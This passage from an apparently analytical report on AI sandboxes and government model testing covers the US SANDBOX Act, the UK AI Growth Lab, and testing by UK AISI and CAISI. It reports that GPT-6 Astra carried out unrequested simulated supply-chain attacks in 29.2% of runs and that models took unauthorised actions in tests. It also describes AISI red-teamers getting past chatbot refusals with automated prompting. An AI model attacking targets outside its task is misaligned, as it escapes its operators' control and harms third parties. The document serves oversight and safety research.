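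The work of Singapore's AI Safety Institute is closer to model testing. UK AISI describes a joint exercise on testing AI agents in which Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity. The participants ran several models on public benchmarks, mainly to learn how the choice of method affects the results. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also covers the control and evaluation of highly capable AI. The Sandbox and the institute share an interest in testing methods, but the Sandbox's rules give the institute no role.

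### What application tests and model tests can reveal

The best argument for testing applications is that the same model can behave differently in different products. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports that one model could pass or fail tests for invented answers depending on its instructions and the subject. Resaro sells application tests and gives no figures for this claim. But the hospital project is consistent with the claim, since accuracy there seemed to depend heavily on the method of extracting facts.

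Some failures also cannot be defined without an application. Changi Airport's testers measured how often its chatbot refused questions it was supposed to answer. Someone testing only the model could not calculate this rate, because a model on its own has no list of questions it is supposed to answer. They also could not check whether a chatbot leaks a manufacturer's confidential files, because the model has no access to those files until someone connects them.

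Model tests are better than application tests at finding dangerous capabilities. None of the Starter Kit's five risks concerns how much a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Red-teaming comes closest, but it measures how well an application resists attack. If an airport chatbot gives no useful help with a cyberattack, its tester may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the answer. A government institute can find out if it has access to the model with its safeguards turned off.

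Model tests can also come earlier than application tests. The hospital's application used a version of Claude, and AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes tests of an anti-money-laundering assistant that used an openly available NVIDIA model. By the time someone tests products like these, many other companies may already be using the same model. If a test before release finds a flaw, the developer can fix it once for everyone, whereas application testers would have to find it separately in each product, and some would miss it.

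An application's test results can also go out of date when the developer replaces the underlying model, even if the company changes nothing else. The hospital would then need to run its 100 reports again, because the new model might extract the facts differently. IMDA's guidance therefore includes monitoring and retesting after launch.

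## Sandboxes that waive rules: the US SANDBOX Act and the UK AI Growth Lab

The EU's national sandboxes offer participants little relief from the rules, and Singapore's offers none. Two proposals from autumn 2025 would make waivers the main benefit of joining a sandbox. The SANDBOX Act, a bill in the US Senate, would let companies apply for waivers of federal agencies' rules lasting up to ten years. The UK's AI Growth Lab would let ministers change or lift specific rules for companies taking part in trials. The US bill has not become law, and the Lab has so far launched only in an advisory form that changes no rules.

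### From application to waiver in the US bill

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* on 10 September 2025. The bill would put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in charge of a federal AI sandbox. OSTP is a policy office, not a regulator, so any rules waived in the sandbox would belong to other agencies.

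Almost any company could apply under the SANDBOX Act. It would have to fall under US jurisdiction and either have a US business or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing its sandbox agreement. Its product would have to use AI at least in part, but would not have to be new. The company would list each rule it wants waived, explain why, and describe how the product would bring at least one benefit, such as new jobs or greater efficiency in the company's own operations. Waivers could cover agencies' regulations, guidance and even "frequently asked questions" pages, but not statutes passed by Congress.

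The applicant must also describe the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. The bill names three kinds: risks to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. Economic damage means "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, so losses from bad investment advice might count only if the practice was also unfair or deceptive. These three are the only risks the bill tells agencies to weigh against the benefits. It does not mention a model's usefulness to someone planning a cyberattack.

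Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads medical scans, and a rule of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stands in the way. The application would go through these steps:

1. OSTP sends the application to the FDA within 14 days.
2. The FDA consults companies and technical experts. It has 90 days to approve or refuse the waiver, and can ask for one extension of 30 days.
3. If the FDA would approve a safer version, it recommends changes. The company has 60 days to make them, and the FDA then has up to 60 days to look again.
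4. If the FDA misses its deadline, OSTP's director must presume that it does not object, and may go ahead.
5. If the FDA refuses, it must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that is and why a partial waiver would not work. The company can appeal to OSTP's director, who has 60 days to decide and can approve the waiver over the FDA's objection.
6. After approval, OSTP has 45 days to give the company a written agreement. The waiver takes effect once the company has entered into that agreement with OSTP and the FDA.

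Without an extension, a revision or an appeal, the company could have its agreement in about five months.

Steps 4 and 5 move much of the power from the agencies to the White House. An understaffed agency could lose its say by being slow, and a well-argued refusal would stand only if OSTP's director accepted it. The director could also apply for a waiver without any company asking, and would apparently then rule on an agency's refusal of that application. Once such a waiver exists, any company can apply to use it. People could still challenge agencies' decisions, renewals and revocations in court, because the bill treats them as final actions.

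A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it up to four times. The director must agree to a renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company is breaking its agreement. While the waiver lasts, the government cannot punish the company for breaking the waived rules as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Customers can still sue for actual damages. The company must also warn them publicly that the product is on trial and may not work as intended.

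If the product harms someone's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive practice, the company must notify OSTP and the relevant agency within 72 hours. It must also send OSTP regular reports on risks, incidents and benefits. But under the bill, a waiver can be revoked only if the company breaks its agreement and doesn't correct the breach after being given at least 30 days to do so. To stop a trial because the product proved more dangerous than expected, an agency would need to have written that condition into the agreement.

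### Where the bill stands

As of June 2026, the bill had no co-sponsors and had seen no action since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*.

It does have support in the White House. President Trump's AI Action Plan endorsed regulatory sandboxes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reported that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, also spoke in favour of them at a Senate hearing the day Cruz introduced the bill.

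Representative Jay Obernolte said in 2025 that he was working on a House companion to Cruz's bill, according to the law firm Akin's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework*. By June 2026 he and Lori Trahan had introduced a different bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Opponents expect that bill to freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. Cruz's bill does not ban state regulation.

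### The UK's AI Growth Lab

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed its own waiver scheme on 21 October 2025. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the call for evidence on the plan, argues that some laws assume a human will do a job that AI can now do. For instance, UK regulations on medical radiation reserve legally accountable roles, including one that covers interpreting scans, for registered healthcare professionals. AI software can flag a possible tumour or draft a report, but it cannot take over that role, however accurate it is. In the Lab, hospitals could try autonomous software under supervision while officials measured the results.

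Most existing UK sandboxes only offer companies advice on the rules. To change the rules for a trial, the government needs new powers from Parliament. Under one option in the call for evidence, an Act would let ministers create each sandbox through laws they make themselves, known as secondary legislation. This legislation would change specified rules for a limited time, and each company's licence would set out its safeguards and monitoring. If a pilot went well, ministers might also use secondary legislation to make the change permanent for everyone.

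The Lab could end a pilot at any time, so a pilot would be easier to stop than a trial under the US bill. The government also intends to set "red lines" around laws that no sandbox could modify, including those on consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights. Customers would keep their existing rights to compensation.

These red lines are still vague. The radiation regulations protect patient safety, yet DSIT uses them as an example of what the Lab might modify. Presumably officials would keep the limits on exposure and relax only the requirement for a human to read the scan, but someone would have to decide where the safety provision ends. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, wanted the red lines to also cover data protection principles and environmental standards.

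DSIT also asked who should run the Lab. A central body could handle products that span several sectors, while individual regulators would know their own sector better. Applicants could include start-ups, large listed companies, public bodies and global AI developers.

### An advisory Lab first

The call for evidence closed on 7 January 2026, and DSIT promised to publish a summary of the responses. An MP later asked whether DSIT planned to publish a response. The minister Kanishka Narayan answered on 5 June that the findings would inform further policy, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records.

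Three days later, the government launched a Lab without waivers. It began with legal services, where four public bodies, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, help companies understand the existing rules. According to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, all legal requirements stay the same and taking part does not amount to approval. In this form, the Lab offers roughly what the FCA offers through individual guidance, but from several regulators at once.

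The UK government plans to obtain the power to waive rules through its Regulating for Growth Bill. Its July guide for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), describes powers that would cover far more than AI, including medicines and autonomous ships. The government would identify a law that blocks a product and legislate for a sandbox before companies could apply. This would let Parliament examine each sandbox in advance, but a company with an urgent problem could wait a long time. HM Treasury's September press release, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), still only promised the powers to help businesses test technologies.

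### Who would test the AI?

Neither proposal requires a technical evaluation of a model. In the US scheme, the applicant describes the risks in writing and the agency consults outside experts, but nobody has to run the software before the waiver begins. An agency could make a test a condition of the agreement, but the bill does not say who would run it and gives CAISI no role. OSTP may inspect the company's records of the trial, which could include results from the company's own tests.

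The UK plans include monitoring and evaluating each pilot to find out whether the product and the changed rule work in practice, not to measure what the underlying model can do. The call for evidence mentions AISI only as a source of knowledge about advanced AI, which a central Lab could use to anticipate new kinds of product.

For software that reads scans, this may be enough. But DSIT also suggests a sandbox for AI agents in professional services. An agent in a law firm might have access to client files and email, so it would be useful to know whether its model tends to go beyond its instructions. A short pilot with a few careful firms might not reveal that tendency.

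### The arguments over waivers

Supporters say that waivers can provide evidence for reform. A regulator that only gives advice can see how a product performs under the current rules, but not what would happen without them. A waiver lets it find out on a small scale before the law changes for everyone. The UK government also fears falling behind countries such as the US, China and Singapore, which it says are already speeding up market pilots and regulatory innovation, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

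DSIT's figures for the economic benefits are weaker than they look. It says sandboxes that modify statutes can bring exceptional returns, and cites the FCA's programme, which cut time to market by 40%. But the FCA cannot waive national law and at first relied mostly on restricted licences, so its success is better evidence for close supervision than for waivers. DSIT also expects participants to attract 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox. Some of that difference could arise because sandboxes choose promising companies that investors might have backed anyway.

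DSIT reports that 60% of businesses responding to an earlier call for evidence called regulation a barrier to using AI. The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* welcomes the Lab but says that the biggest barriers are a lack of skills and data that is not ready for AI. Both could be true, since a waiver doesn't help a company that has nobody to install the software, but the law is the decisive barrier to autonomous scan-reading.

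In the United States, critics worry more about how far the waivers would reach. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report by Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's text partly supports this charge. A product qualifies if it uses any AI, so a factory that adds AI to its production line could ask for relief from rules that have little to do with AI. OSTP would also send Congress a yearly list of rules to repeal or amend, and the bill sets up a fast-track vote with at most two hours of debate in the House.

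Supporters can reply that the agency must weigh the risks in each case and that only Congress can make a repeal permanent. That reply is fair for permanent changes but less convincing for temporary ones, which could last ten years and which OSTP could grant against the agency's advice.

The consumer group Public Citizen also objected to OSTP's power to overrule agencies, and said the plan "treats Americans as test subjects". Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) quotes the group's further argument that record company valuations disprove the claim that regulation holds AI companies back. But a large AI company's value is weak evidence of whether a particular rule keeps a useful medical product off the market. The objection about test subjects is harder to answer. The bill requires a public warning, but a patient may not know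 that the hospital is using a trial product, let alone have read the notice on the manufacturer's website.

The UK government denies that its bill is about deregulation. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026) quotes the government's assurance that the bill will not undermine consumer protections, workers' rights or regulators' independence. The planned red lines and the power to stop a pilot make this more believable than it would be for the US bill. Even so, a pilot may make the reform look better than it is, because companies in the pilot know that officials are watching, and those that benefit later from a permanent change will not have the same supervision.

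### What a waiver is worth to a frontier developer

A waiver is valuable to a company if a rule keeps it from reaching customers. The law firm Steptoe, in *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI*, sees the US bill as a potentially powerful tool for organisations in highly regulated industries. Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* gives energy, infrastructure, healthcare and education as examples. These are all sectors where people use AI, whereas a developer that only releases a frontier model faces far fewer rules.

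The UK has no general AI law. It relies on broader laws covering subjects such as data protection, product safety and online safety, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In November 2026, a committee of MPs found that the government had no statutory power to access models, and that developers did not have to complete an independently scrutinised safety assessment before deployment. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists both among ten weaknesses. In the US, testing by CAISI is also voluntary, so neither government has a required test to waive.

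The table compares the main kinds of rule that could affect a frontier developer or its customers.

| Rule | When it applies | Could a waiver remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US agency rules for a sector, such as medical devices | When someone uses the model in that sector | Yes, under the SANDBOX Act |
| US ban on unfair or deceptive trade practices | At release and in use | No, because it is a statute |
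| US state AI laws | Depends on the state | No, because the bill covers only federal agencies' rules |
| UK medical radiation regulations | When a hospital uses the model to read scans | Possibly, as one of DSIT's own examples |
| UK data protection law | Whenever the developer or a customer handles personal data | Undecided, because it is not on DSIT's list of red lines |
| UK consumer protection and intellectual property law | In training, at release or in use | No, if DSIT keeps its planned red lines |
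| EU AI Act duties for GPAI models | When the developer offers the model in the EU | No, because neither government can waive EU law |

Waivers could most clearly remove rules on how AI is used in a particular sector. Rules that apply to the model itself, such as copyright law, mostly stay in place. Developers might welcome relief from copyright law because they train models on huge amounts of text and images. But the UK government intends to protect intellectual property, and US copyright is set by statute, which the SANDBOX Act does not cover.

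Neither scheme would protect developers from consumer lawsuits. The US bill's protection is against government enforcement, although the Reason Foundation says the bill offers "temporary liability protections".

A frontier developer could still benefit indirectly. If a hospital won a waiver to read scans with a frontier model, the developer would sell more access. But the hospital would be the applicant, and the developer would not have to show the model to anyone. A developer that sold its own medical or legal product would benefit more directly and might well apply. Even then, neither proposal entitles the sandbox authority to a version of the model without its safeguards.

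A waiver therefore gives a government little to bargain with if it wants early access to a frontier model. The government would have to offer something else, such as protection from liability, or make testing compulsory.

The UK government took a step towards compulsory testing in October 2026, when it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The committee of MPs wants to go further and create a regulator that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment. If Parliament passed such rules, a waiver could become very valuable to a frontier developer, since it might bring a release forward by weeks or months. But it would also remove the safety check that the rules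 were meant to guarantee.

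## Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI has no legal power to demand access to frontier models. Even so, it had tested more than 30 models by January 2026, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Voluntary agreements gave AISI early access to two of the most powerful models of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. In September, despite these agreements, AISI did not get early access to a third, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

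### A research body inside government

AISI is part of central government and has no separate legal status as a regulator. It began in DSIT, but in July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided DSIT's functions among other departments and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In late November, AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT.

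The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, but it remained a research body. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give it statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that approach, the FCA deals with a bank's chatbot, and AISI gives the government evidence about the underlying models. But an unreleased model has no point of use, so no sector regulator is clearly responsible for it.

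AISI's relations with Parliament have also been awkward. Liam Byrne chairs the House of Commons committee that called for a new AI regulator. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet the committee and had then offered a date when MPs would be away.

### Agreements, staff and money

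Microsoft signed an agreement with AISI in May 2026. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, the agreement covers research into evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. It also covers how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. Such agreements are voluntary, so AISI depends on the developer's goodwill with each new model.

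Companies' willingness to give AISI access to their models was in doubt from early on. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 the Commons science committee raised concerns about press reports that AISI could not get access to some models before release, despite what companies had agreed at Bletchley Park.

AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026, compared with about two dozen researchers in February 2024. They came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile republished by The Indian Express.

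AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, which also reports that the government provided £240 million in 2025, enough for between three and four years at that rate. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, puts CAISI's funding at about $10 million a year, or one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million (roughly £60 million) for AISI. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

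None of these figures separates salaries from compute. AISI can test a model without owning the machines needed to run it, because the model normally stays on the developer's servers. Repeating a long agent test still costs money, which may be one reason some of the most demanding tests are run only a few times.

Other testers can reuse some of UK AISI's work. The institute already offered Inspect, a software toolkit for evaluations, and in June 2026 it released more of the software behind its tests.

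### Testing safeguards

AISI's red team tries to get models to answer requests that their developers want them to refuse. The Indian Express describes one session in which four experts asked a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a detailed recipe. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

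According to the same profile, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a developer could hardly promise to release only models that AISI cannot break. Knowing how much time and skill an attack takes is more useful. Safeguards that take specialists six hours to break may stop a casual user, though they offer less protection if the specialists' method becomes public.

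AISI also tests dangerous capabilities directly, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Indian Express reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

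In AISI's main test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. It completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

One failure can end an attack that requires a long chain of steps, so a modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase a model's chance of completing it. If every step were equally hard and success on one did not affect the next, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish all 32 only about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). With a success rate of a little over 96% per step, it would finish 30% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model may recover from a mistake.

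Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can complete the attack, but give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. If a second model succeeded once or five times in ten attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

Even a low success rate could matter if an attacker can keep trying. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83%. In a real company, though, the first failed attempt might alert the security staff, who could then block the rest. How far the result applies to real networks depends on how closely the simulation resembles one, including whether anyone in it is watching for intruders.

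On 15 April, while Mythos was still closed to the public, the UK government told business leaders in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that AISI had found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than earlier models. It warned them that AI could now find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, which had previously taken rare expertise.

The test's effect on Anthropic is harder to determine. Before AISI published its results, the company had already announced that it would hold the model back, so the restriction is not evidence that AISI changed the company's plans. AISI may have influenced other decisions in private.

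### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported some of the results.

AISI tested, entirely in simulation, whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. This was a form of safeguards-off access because OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, were off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, reaching its target by tampering with software the target relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

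The Mythos test measured whether a model could complete an attack. The Astra result also shows how often a model carried one out unprompted, which matters to companies that want to give AI agents access to their systems. The 29.2% figure does not estimate how often customers would see such behaviour, because they use Astra with its filters on and mostly for other tasks. But the comparison with the older model suggests this tendency grew with the model's skill.

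The results became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI started to release the model. OpenAI may have received them earlier, but its first customers had to decide whether to use Astra before they could see the results.

### What AISI can do about a bad result

AISI can tell the developer what it found and suggest a remedy. The minister Kanishka Narayan said in April 2026 that AISI assesses safeguards and suggests mitigations to companies (Parallel Parliament). Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that developers try to fix the problems and report back: "They actually strengthen their system with us."

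That is direct testimony that developers change their safeguards because of AISI's tests. But Davies did not name a flaw or describe how a developer fixed it. Ministers have been just as general. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan spoke of working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before many people use the systems. To judge how well this works, an outsider would need to know what AISI found, what the developer changed and whether the same attack still succeeded afterwards. Some of this has to stay secret until the flaw is fixed, but the developer could publish it then.

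AISI cannot make a developer fix anything or delay a release. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

AISI's other option is to warn people who do have power. It works with Britain's national security agencies, and ministers can pass on its findings, as they did in the letter to businesses. In October 2026 Narayan gave AISI a part in planning the response to incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By then, AI models had taken unauthorised actions during tests, including some run by AISI.

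In late November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They found no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to MPs on 30 November and said he wanted the G20 to agree on AI safeguards in 2027. He also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

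AISI therefore has some influence over national policy but much less over the release of a particular model, which it can affect only if it gets access to the model in time.

### How access failed in September 2026

The first sign of trouble came with Mythos 5.1, which AISI did not get. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to add more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation, according to Business Standard.

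AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to the Business and Trade Committee that month that AISI lacked access. He wrote that no organisation outside the US had the model, so Anthropic had not singled out AISI. He also pointed out that AISI had tested Astra before release. He argued that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models representing jumps in capability across the industry, as Mint reported.

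This was a reasonable defence of AISI's overall record. But testing a competitor's model cannot always make up for missing one, because two models with similar general abilities may have different weaknesses and safeguards.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

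Politico thought that Anthropic had followed this request with Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic declined to comment. The company had good reason to take an informal request seriously. In June that year, the US government had suddenly imposed export controls on its Fable and Mythos-class models, and Anthropic had disabled access to them for everyone, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

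The White House had asked to test models first, not to ban British testing permanently, but the order of testing can determine whether AISI tests a model before release at all. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If a US review lasts until launch day, AISI can still examine the public version, but too late to help fix a flaw before customers encounter it.

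### The reversal in October

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

In a speech in London the next day, Narayan said the government had worked with the US and the developers to "retain" AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he mentioned talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland. He said AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

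The reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model does not show that either company had started sharing again. Narayan did not list the other models or say that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

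When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

At the end of November Burnham offered developers AISI's help in evaluating their models independently. It was still an offer that they could decline.

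### Would compulsion win better access?

The UK government has argued that close collaboration is the best way to get access. Part of the case is that AISI offers developers expertise they cannot easily get elsewhere. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that only bodies such as AISI, CAISI and the agencies they work with have the expertise needed to test for national security risks. A developer that wants this expertise may share an early version of its model, turn off the filters and explain odd results. A developer acting under a legal order might do only what the order requires and have its lawyers check every answer.

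AISI's access in 2026 lends this argument some support, but it was uneven.

| Model | Month | AISI's access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Tested while the model was closed to the public |
| Mythos and Fable models | By June | Access before release, according to a minister in the House of Lords |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Tested before release, with cyber filters off |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | None when Anthropic released it |
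| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September | Uncertain, because of the White House's request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Under test by 12 October |

The minister's statement about Mythos and Fable is in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a transcript of proceedings in the Lords. Together with the tests of Mythos Preview and Astra, it shows that goodwill can get a foreign government access that very few others have. AISI was also able to disclose its partners' failings without losing that access. In August it reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in tests, and it still tested Astra before release.

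The failure in September had a different cause. Anthropic and OpenAI's own government asked them to wait, and AISI had no way to counter that request. There is no sign that either company had stopped trusting AISI or valuing its expertise. Access apparently returned through talks between governments, so AISI's good relations with developers were not enough on their own.

A British law might not have helped with Mythos 5.1. The UK could require a test before a company offers a model to British customers, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 outside the United States. The Commons committee notes that most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

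A law could do more for a model that a developer wants to sell in Britain. The company could then tell the White House that it must give AISI access or postpone its British launch, which would be a stronger position than citing a voluntary agreement. The US government might still insist on going first, and British customers would have to wait, but they would not be using a model that AISI had never seen.

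Compulsion also threatens trust less than the government's argument implies. Firms compete for places in the FCA's sandbox even though the FCA can punish them. They have an extra motive, since they need its permission to trade, but their example still suggests that companies can cooperate with an authority that has legal powers if they get something useful from it.

The committee's proposal is meant to keep the benefits of both approaches. According to the Society for Computers & Law, AISI would continue to provide technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims and pause dangerous training or testing. AISI's staff could still work with developers as fellow researchers, but some developers might volunteer less than they do now because a bad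 result might reach the regulator. The law would therefore have to specify the minimum access that testers need, including time to test before release and a version of the model with the safeguards off.

AISI can test open-weight models without permission because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It already tests some openly available models to see how quickly advanced capabilities spread. Once the weights are published, however, nobody can recall the copies, so a voluntary agreement or a law would help only if it gave AISI access before publication. The committee notes that many of these models come from Chinese developers, over whom the UK has little influence.

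## Testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI has agreements with five American AI developers that let it test their models before release. Like AISI, it cannot demand access to a model or block its release, but other parts of the US government have stronger powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, used export law to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone. Testing is still formally voluntary, but developers now know what the government can do if it objects to a release.

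### The agreements

CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. A 2023 executive order by President Biden established it as the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Trump had told the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, MeriTalk reported.

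The institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It renegotiated both to reflect the Commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

CAISI often gets access to models with their safeguards turned off, and some tests can take place in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. A standards agency needs this help because testers may need secret knowledge that only another agency has, for example to judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work.

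NIST said in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The figure appears to include tests after release, so it does not show how often CAISI examined a model early enough to influence its launch. It is also hard to compare with AISI's count of more than 30 models, because CAISI may have evaluated the same model several times.

### A published evaluation: DeepSeek V4 Pro

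CAISI published a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek had already released the weights, so this was not a pre-deployment test, but the report shows how CAISI works when it can explain its methods.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the centre used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose them before seeing the results, so it could not pick only the tests on which DeepSeek did badly. To check its setup, it repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and got the same result. It used UK AISI's Inspect toolkit for tasks that required an agent.

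CAISI then combined the results with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises as ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI's software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. The table shows the overall scores and five of the nine benchmarks.

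| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (expert scientific reasoning) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics competition) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
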